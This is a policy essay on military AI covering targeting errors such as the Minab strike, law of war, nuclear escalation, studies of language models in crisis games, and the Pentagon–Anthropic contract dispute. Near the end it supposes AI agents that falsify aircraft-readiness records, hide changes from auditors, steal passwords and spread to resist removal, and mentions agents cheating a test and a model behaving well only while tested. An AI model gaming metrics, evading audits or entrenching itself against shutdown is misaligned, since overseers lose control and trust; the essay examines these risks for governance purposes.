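A model can also deteriorate after an army starts using it, which engineers call drift. Its users may not notice, because they can't see how it reaches its answers. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for a review after a substantial update to a model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive doesn't define "substantial" or specify how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning.

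Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue for military guardrails without relying on the premise of catastrophic AI risk. They think debates about existential risk from future AI are too far removed from how today's weapons behave. They want stricter oversight of any military system that depends on machine learning, has its weaknesses, and helps people decide whether to use lethal force. That includes decision-support systems like Maven, even when a human approves every strike. Under their proposal, governments would agree on common testing standards, but each would test its own weapons and keep the details secret. The proposal would ban only a few uses outright, such as AI that gives orders to soldiers or makes nuclear launch decisions.

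### Deference to machines

Human approval protects civilians only if the human is willing to disagree with the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then gave its own opinion. It disagreed at random, yet its disagreement still led people to reverse their judgements.

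Trained soldiers may be better than civilians at judging how far to trust an algorithm's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did this better than similar members of the public in several countries. This is a good reason to doubt that soldiers will simply obey software, though the cadets were taking a survey, without the pressure of having to approve a thousand targets before a war begins.

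The deference at Minab was less direct. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that nobody has shown that AI decided to attack the school. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target and remained confident in the same wrong record. Another reviewer looking at that record would probably have approved the target too. A more useful rule would require someone to search for evidence against striking each target, in sources the earlier reviewers had not used.

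### Law and responsibility

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties apply whatever one thinks about the future of AI. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the Minab target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

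Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they can't read subtle signs of what people intend. A man with a rifle could be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender. A Just Security essay cites a more fundamental objection from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that machines cannot make the legal judgements the law of war requires, even if they behave predictably. This objection would still apply however accurate the weapons became. It applies less strongly to decision-support systems, because a person still makes the final judgement, at least formally.

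Human Rights Watch also warns that opaque and unpredictable weapons would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable. The Minab strike suggests responsibility can be hard to assign even when people make all the decisions. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting errors in it. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but some military staff had expected Maven to catch the errors. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject the target. The Pentagon could have required such a feature in the contract before the war.

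### Did fear of extinction lower the standards?

Some critics think the premise has made military AI more dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that talk of existential risk and of an arms race with China has displaced established safety engineering. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies.

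Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

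Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have borrowed this vocabulary and changed its meaning. Under their safety frameworks, the companies assess whether a model might cause a large-scale catastrophe or undermine its developers' safety measures. The frameworks don't specify a tolerable rate of failure or a particular use. A model could therefore pass without anyone knowing how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. In traditional engineering, even the lowest of the four standard safety levels allows a protective system to fail at most one time in ten. Maven's 60% accuracy would be very poor for anything people rely on for protection, though the comparison isn't direct because people check Maven's output.

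Khlaaf and West cite Task Force Lima as evidence that the new approach has reached the armed forces. The Pentagon set up the group to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It tested broad capabilities instead of fitness for specific missions, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

This shows that looser methods and talk of extinction arrived at about the same time, but not that one caused the other. Khlaaf and West rely mostly on opinion articles, company frameworks and descriptions of Pentagon programmes. A decision in which officials relaxed a military standard and gave existential risk as the reason would be much stronger evidence.

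Several facts suggest that the military's use of AI and its weaker protection of civilians have causes other than belief in catastrophic AI risk. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military introduced Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, more than five years before the best-known statement on extinction risk from AI. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth dismantled the civilian-protection programme while making "lethality" a top priority. Trump and the Pentagon's Emil Michael have both dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe.

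Khlaaf and West's argument about the arms race is stronger. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, the law professor Scott Sullivan (2026) quotes the AI Acceleration Strategy, in which the Pentagon describes adoption as a "race" and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon has evidently picked up the word "alignment" from the AI safety field, but officials are prepared to accept the risk of getting it wrong. The premise is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for racing, but the fear of falling behind China can speed up military adoption without it.

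Khlaaf and West's remedy doesn't depend on their account of the cause. They want public institutions to decide how many failures are tolerable, and the military to test each system for the job it will do. Someone who believes in catastrophic AI risk could agree with both proposals.

### Why armies adopt AI quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their forecast of slow adoption. Sullivan, who teaches at West Point, argues that the factors that usually slow adoption, such as liability and the consequences of mistakes, are weak in armed forces or even have the opposite effect.

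A hospital has good reason to wait before buying a diagnostic tool, because a bad one may harm its patients and get it sued. But a general who waits to adopt AI may have to fight an enemy who already uses it. The Pentagon's strategy adds to the pressure by reviewing the funding of exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate AI".

Armies also leave others to bear much of the loss when they fail. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and taxpayers will bear the loss if some of these fail. Civilians near a target have far more to lose. Ukraine has invited foreign companies to test their weapons at the front, where they get results much faster than in ordinary trials. If the weapons fail, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

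Secrecy makes military AI mistakes harder to correct. A judge can find out that a chatbot invented a legal precedent, but if a targeting system picks the wrong house, the evidence may be classified or buried under rubble, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

The speed of adoption fits Sullivan's argument. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026, and the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). But a weapon that misses the enemy or hits its own side can lose a battle, so commanders have a strong reason to want AI that works. They have much less to lose from mistakes that kill foreign civilians, so outside rules matter most for preventing those. Employees can sometimes slow adoption too. Google left Maven in 2018 after its staff protested, but Palantir took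 over the work.

Sullivan concludes that legal duties should begin when an army designs or buys a system, with stronger reviews before anyone uses it in a strike. He has little hope for international limits in the near term.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Sullivan's main example is the war in Gaza. He writes that AI tools such as Lavender and Habsora (the Gospel) let the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day.

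The numbers come from a 2023 Ynetnews interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He was describing an earlier conflict, in May 2021, and named neither tool. He credited a new Targeting Directorate, in which AI helped hundreds of officers and soldiers. Israel attacked about half of the 100 daily targets. Common Dreams later attributed the same comparison to an unnamed source.

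Taken literally, the increase is 730-fold, but Kochavi was comparing a past year with a day of war. In a 2022 speech covered by JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, he said Israel could now find a year's worth of targets in "a month or two", depending on the front. That would be a 6- to 12-fold increase, which is probably a better guide to the lasting change. Neither figure separates the software's effect from the work of hundreds of people.

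Israel greatly increased the scale of its bombing in the war that began in October 2023. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December. That is an average of more than 300 a day. The military said it used AI to select many of the targets.

Sullivan's legal point doesn't depend on the exact increase. The law judges the proportionality of each attack by comparing its expected civilian harm with its expected military advantage, and sets no limit on total civilian harm. Suppose an army expects each strike to kill two civilians, and that this is lawful given the value of the targets. Then 50 strikes a year would kill about 100 civilians. If the army found and attacked 12 times as many targets of the same value, it would kill about 1,200. At Kochavi's wartime rate of 100 targets a day, with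 half of them attacked, it would kill about 100 civilians a day. Every strike could be lawful in all three cases.

In principle, the test should become stricter as the target list expands from commanders to junior fighters, because killing a junior fighter gains an army less and so justifies less harm to civilians. Israel reportedly did the opposite. According to an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, summarised by Common Dreams, the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a senior official rose from dozens to hundreds. Sources in a later +972 investigation, reposted by Green Social Thought, said that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people and that the army had several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander. These claims come from anonymous intelligence sources.

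If they are accurate, officers raised the permitted harm per strike while AI helped to multiply the strikes, so the death toll can't show the software's separate effect. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman also emphasises that the two changes came together. One of +972's sources, quoted in Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023), insisted that the army knew how many civilians were in each home and that "everything is intentional". More accurate software wouldn't have saved the people those officers had decided they could kill. A requirement to review the total expected harm across a campaign might have saved some of them, whether analysts or algorithms found the targets.

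### The case against new limits

Many defence officials think existing rules are enough. The law of war binds a commander whether a target came from a computer or a paper map, and Directive 3000.09 already covers testing, training and design. A rule that a person must approve every shot could be impossible to follow when missiles are seconds away or when hundreds of drones are acting together. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that Israeli military lawyers must approve every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. If the strike on Minab broke existing law, as the UN investigators found, the United States could start by enforcing that law.

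A lawyer who approves a target relies on the same records as everyone else, and reviewing targets one at a time can't limit the total harm. Policy is also easier to undo than law. Human Rights Watch says a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

A guardrail that slows every attack could also lead to the deaths of some of the people it was meant to protect, and of soldiers waiting for support. An army that finds a rocket launcher an hour sooner may save the people the launcher was about to hit. Kochavi argued that precise long-range strikes save soldiers by reducing the need for ground assaults. The size of this effect is hard to judge because armies and their suppliers publish so little. According to the Just Security essay, Palantir's chief executive suggested that software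 was giving Ukraine an edge over Russia, but the company released no figures to support him.

The most appealing argument for automation is that people make terrible mistakes without it. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, because it can compare years of satellite images and a simple internet search would have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to check every target against public maps. In 2022, before the much larger war in Gaza, Kochavi claimed that Israel's recent operations there had killed two civilians for every combatant, compared with seven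 in other Western campaigns.

The limited evidence from actual use is less encouraging. Shabibi's analysis of early strikes in Somalia found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which rose after the US military introduced Maven. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, nobody correctly identified the people in the vehicle Maven had detected.

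Even if AI improves accuracy, it may not reduce the number of mistakes. If it halves the share of targets that are wrong but lets an army attack four times as many targets, the army will hit twice as many wrong ones. Anyone who defends automation on humanitarian grounds therefore has to show that commanders will use some of the time it saves to check targets, rather than using all of it to find more.

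That checking need not be very slow. A half-hour search for evidence of civilians at each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for a team of ten. US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, had a civilian-protection team of ten before Hegseth's cuts reduced it to one. Five days might be too long just before a war, but the site at Minab had been in American records for years, so it could have been checked earlier, and the school had its own website.

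## Could military AI itself cause a catastrophe?

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths or more across several regions of the world within several years. It would take thousands of strikes like the one on Minab, which killed more than 150 people, to reach that threshold. Maas et al. think autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause that many deaths in the near future. They worry much more about AI in and around nuclear forces, because the weapons that could kill millions already exist.

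### False alarms and nuclear command

AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if no government let software launch a missile. Satellites and radars watch for an attack, analysts interpret the signals, leaders decide whether to respond, and crews carry out the order. Leaders can mistake an error in the first two steps for fact. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the case and notes that AI could give leaders more time by recognising an attack sooner, but could also raise false alarms.

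Even a very accurate warning system could be dangerous, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system raises one false alarm per century, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Over a thousand years there would be about ten false alarms and one real attack, so an officer who always believed the system would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Officers might still believe it, because people can trust accurate software too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which people wrongly deferred to software more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

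Maas and colleagues distinguish several ways in which AI could help to start a nuclear war:

- A leader could act on wrong information, such as a false warning.
- A third party could set two nuclear powers against each other, for example by hacking one side's command system.
- Human and machine errors could combine to cause a launch that no properly informed leader had ordered.
- A government could attack deliberately because it thought AI had given it the ability to strike first and win.

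Military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it isn't part of a nuclear system. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that such AI can leave leaders less time to decide, and that autonomous systems able to threaten a rival's nuclear forces could make the rival doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack. A country that wrongly believes enemy drones can track its submarines may still decide to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack.

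Few governments seem to want fully automated launch. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, which had a small human crew but could launch the country's arsenal semi-automatically if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise rules out the most direct danger, a launch that no human decided on, but the human in charge would still depend on the warning system's reports.

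### Escalation faster than people can follow

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders feel they must authorise a response before they understand what is happening. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats. One boat misidentifies a civilian radar as a weapon and jams it. The other navy's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and sinks the boat, and the first navy's remaining boats fire back. If each reaction takes two seconds, the two sides could make 150 moves in the five minutes a commander needs to find out about the first one. By then ships are sinking, and neither government knows whether the other ordered the attack.

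This battle would become a catastrophe only if leaders concluded that the attack was deliberate, committed more forces, and perhaps used nuclear weapons. People could still stop the escalation at each of those points, although they would be frightened and badly informed.

Dozens of countries have used automatic anti-missile guns on their ships for years, with fairly reassuring results. But these guns defend a single ship against incoming missiles and don't pursue an attacker or retaliate against its base, so their record is little help in judging systems that could. A navy could keep its automatic defences and still require a person to approve any attack on a crewed ship or on another country's territory.

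### Could swarms kill a million people?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has suggested that a small drone built to find and kill one person could cost as little as $100. If half the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, an attack that killed 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford.

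Maas and colleagues see other barriers. Insect-sized drones lack the power and range to do much more than reconnaissance. Larger ones have to be built in factories, and in 2019 the world's armed forces were forecast to buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, while consumers bought around five million drones in 2020. These figures predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where both armies have used small attack drones in huge numbers, so production is probably a much weaker barrier now. An attacker would still find it difficult to bring an enormous number of drones within range of its victims. A nuclear-armed state would also gain little from a swarm that did less damage.

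Terrorists would find it even harder to prepare an attack of that size without anyone noticing. They could do more harm by using a few drones to spread a pathogen or attack a nuclear power station, but then most of the danger would come from the pathogen or the radiation, and the drones might not need to be autonomous.

Maas and colleagues say researchers have paid too little attention to mass repression and genocide. A government that attacked its own population wouldn't have to send its drones abroad, and could start with people it already had under surveillance. Such an attack might not meet their threshold for a catastrophe, which requires deaths in several regions, but it would be catastrophic for the society that suffered it.

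### How language models behave in crisis games

Armed forces are also considering language models as advisers, and researchers have tested how such models handle a crisis. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model play all eight fictional countries in each simulation, which covered 14 days. They tested five models in three scenarios (one peaceful, one that began with an invasion and one with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

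Rivera and colleagues scored the models' 27 available actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to be helpful and safe, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

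These models are now very old, and a user's instructions can change the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it in a few dozen words to think about de-escalation before acting lowered its average score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48%. The paper concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But the model still became more aggressive over the two weeks, and the study didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. Equally short instructions could presumably make a model more reckless.

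The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models didn't see, including 450 for the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

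At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances (a game against itself counts twice) in which it reached each level:

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

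The last column includes accidental wars, because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents in war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it chose a less extreme move, so Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule. The rule may have affected the other columns too, since accidents happened in 86% of games and opponents couldn't tell them from deliberate attacks.

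Two of Payne's other findings are harder to attribute to the accident rule. No model made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the available actions were concessions. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A defence ministry that tested such a model only in scenarios without deadlines could therefore badly misjudge how it would behave in a real crisis.

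### Why the results differ so much

Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems based on language models, found far less nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of responses. The models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model.

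Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. Part of it comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of Payne's games, where a player could face a deadline, a losing position and an opponent who kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions.

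The rules of a game also affect how it ends. All of Payne's games produced a winner, whereas RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. None of these experiments can therefore show how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real war.

Military advice from AI models can be unreliable. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something less extreme in others. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and bring their commander very different advice. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising, with models choosing a nuclear option in 31% of answers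 for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences in the answers may be reasonable.

### Would a commander take the advice?

Computer Weekly points out that Payne didn't study how people would use an AI adviser. A model that recommends escalation is much less dangerous if commanders ignore it. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), suggests they might. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. They distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations.

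People in the earlier simulations deferred to a robot, but distrusting a machine can also be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

Nuclear decisions differ from targeting because a leader may have only minutes and has never made such a decision before. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on AI advice in nuclear command, argues that such advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. A more direct test would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Until researchers run that test, the crisis games are better evidence about which models to keep out of a command centre than about how likely war is.

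### A military model that nobody can stop

All the dangers described so far come from systems that make mistakes or do exactly what a reckless government wants. They could arise with today's technology, although a swarm large enough to kill a million people would need much greater production. Loss of control requires the stronger premise that AI could outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

Suppose an air force uses thousands of AI agents to schedule repairs, order parts and maintain software at its bases, and judges them by how many aircraft they report as ready to fly. Some agents find that changing the records is easier than getting the aircraft repaired. They hide the changes from auditors, collect passwords and spread to other networks so that nobody can undo their work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did similar things to cheat on a test. To cause a catastrophe, the air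 force's agents would also have to survive every attempt to remove them, and either control something lethal or deceive the people who do.

Nobody has shown that current models could take those last two steps. People stopped the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and an air force can keep its most important weapons off the networks its agents use. But an army has some disadvantages that a software company doesn't. Secrecy means fewer outsiders can notice a problem, and agents built for cyber warfare need skills that would also help them escape. An army at war may also be unable to switch off the system that supplies its troops.

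The same agents could behave well for years and then become dangerous after an upgrade. Someone who thinks AI will never be much more capable than its human overseers can treat this as a problem of testing and security, but anyone who expects superintelligence has to ask whether tests would work at all. A superintelligent system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

### What the stronger premise puts first

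*Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that people who expect AI to become powerful and autonomous prioritise controlling frontier models, the computers that train them and the data centres that hold them.

For a defence ministry, this means paying less attention to whether a system carries a weapon. An armed drone with simple image-recognition software might kill a few dozen people if it fails. The repair agents in the example above are unarmed, but they could reach every base in the country. Rules for autonomous weapons would put the drone through many more checks than the agents, but a ministry that accepted the stronger premise would worry more about the agents.

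It would first try to stop anyone from stealing or secretly altering its models, since a rival could study a stolen copy for weaknesses or run it without safeguards. It would also give each agent access only to the systems its task required, keep agents away from nuclear networks, and log their actions where they couldn't alter the record. The Federation of American Scientists recommends audit logs, independent review and approval rules that become stricter as the danger rises.

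The ministry would also need to be able to shut its AI down. Commanders will hesitate to turn the agents off if nobody remembers how to schedule repairs without them, so the armed forces would have to keep practising without AI. They would also have to protect the shutdown switch from an enemy who would want to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of this, since they also want operators to limit what an AI system can reach. The disagreement is over whether these precautions are enough. If agents may eventually be better at breaking into networks than people are at defending them, the safest policy is to keep the most capable models out of some military work. That would be a large sacrifice for a danger that might not exist, and a rival might not do the same.

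### Does fear of the future crowd out present harm?

A ministry has a limited number of engineers and reviewers. If it assigns them to study whether agents might resist shutdown, they can't spend that time checking whether a school is on a target list. This mistake will harm civilians in today's wars, while the benefits may go to people who were never in danger.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think fear can help instead. They point out that fear of nuclear war built public support for arms control, and they expect fear of military AI to create pressure for new rules in the same way. This reading of history is plausible, but it doesn't show whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of another.

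The history of the debate shows little sign of such a trade-off. Maas and colleagues write that researchers on global catastrophic risk had mostly neglected near-term military AI, while opponents of autonomous weapons mainly argued from law and human dignity, so the two groups long worked on different problems. The Future of Life Institute, well known for warning about superintelligence, also made films in 2017 and 2021 warning about small killer drones. In December 2023, several months after the famous statement on extinction risk, 152 countries voted for the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The warnings about extinction clearly didn't end interest in nearer dangers, but this doesn't show whether governments would have done more without them.

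The Pentagon's cuts to civilian protection don't show displacement either, because they came from leaders who dismiss warnings of an AI catastrophe. A government that takes those warnings seriously could still make the same mistake, because securing a model's code doesn't protect a family living next to a wrongly listed target. It could guard against this by giving civilian protection its own staff and a budget that officials could not move to frontier AI.

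## What happened when Anthropic set limits on military use?

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to adopt AI much faster and to stop buying models that came with restrictions on lawful uses. Anthropic, which supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions. By the end of February President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic.

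### The January strategy

Hegseth set out the policy in a six-page memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and launched seven projects to speed up its use. One would give leading AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Another would develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

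Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is department policy, not statute, so under the memo's wording the board could probably waive parts of it.

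Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is reasonable for some of this work. If a model misunderstands an instruction while drafting a letter, somebody can rewrite the letter. The same misunderstanding could kill people if the model is helping to choose targets, but Hegseth didn't distinguish between these uses. Someone who accepts the premise of catastrophic AI risk would also object to the 30-day target. If misaligned models become more dangerous as they become more capable, the target would give the military the most dangerous ones when people have had the least time to study them.

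The memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until early July, to add an "any lawful use" clause to every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause can't forbid a use that the law allows.

### A contract with two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

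The military used a version called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public one. For example, the military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change a model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

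In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. From early December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

### The February deadline

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security and letting the government exclude the company from defence work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use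 the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide it without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

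The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon's whole case for it was a four-page memo that Michael had written one working day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days after writing the memo, he told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about the latest draft contract.

### What other suppliers accepted

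OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a rival, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

A supplier that has agreed to any lawful use has little ground for complaint if officials find a lawful way around its filters. Anthropic's contractual ban had a different weakness, because the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. For strong assurance, a supplier would need filters, a ban and a way to check how the military used its models.

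Hegseth's order covers every contract for AI services, so any company that wants one must now accept the same clause or persuade the Pentagon to make an exception.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said humans made the final decisions. This doesn't establish that Claude was one of those tools. But according to Claims Journal, Michael told reporters in September that "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" had moved away from Anthropic months earlier. Maven, the targeting platform, must therefore have used Anthropic's models at some point. Because Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, Claude may well have had a role in the early ones.

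Anthropic's two limits would not have ruled this out, because they covered autonomous warfare and people approved the targets in Iran. The limits also could not have prevented a mistake like the strike on the school in Minab, where people had relied on an outdated record. Anthropic had restricted a use of AI that might become common, but the military could still use Claude in ways that were already part of its wars.

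### Do Anthropic's reasons need the premise?

Amodei based his argument about weapons on Claude's abilities at the time. He told Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped could agree, and might be even more worried about arming such a system.

The Pentagon could answer that it tests each model itself and doesn't need a supplier to tell it what works, but that answer is weaker now that Hegseth has told officials to clear obstacles in testing. If tests one day showed that Claude made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic would need a reason other than unreliability to keep the ban.

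Anthropic's argument about surveillance could still hold after such improvements. The company held that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An analyst might need an hour to compile a profile of one person from records the government may lawfully use. At that rate, profiling 260 million adults would take 130,000 analysts a full working year, so in practice the government can't do it. AI could remove that obstacle without a change in the law, and an "any lawful use" standard doesn't protect people from surveillance that lawmakers never thought to prohibit.

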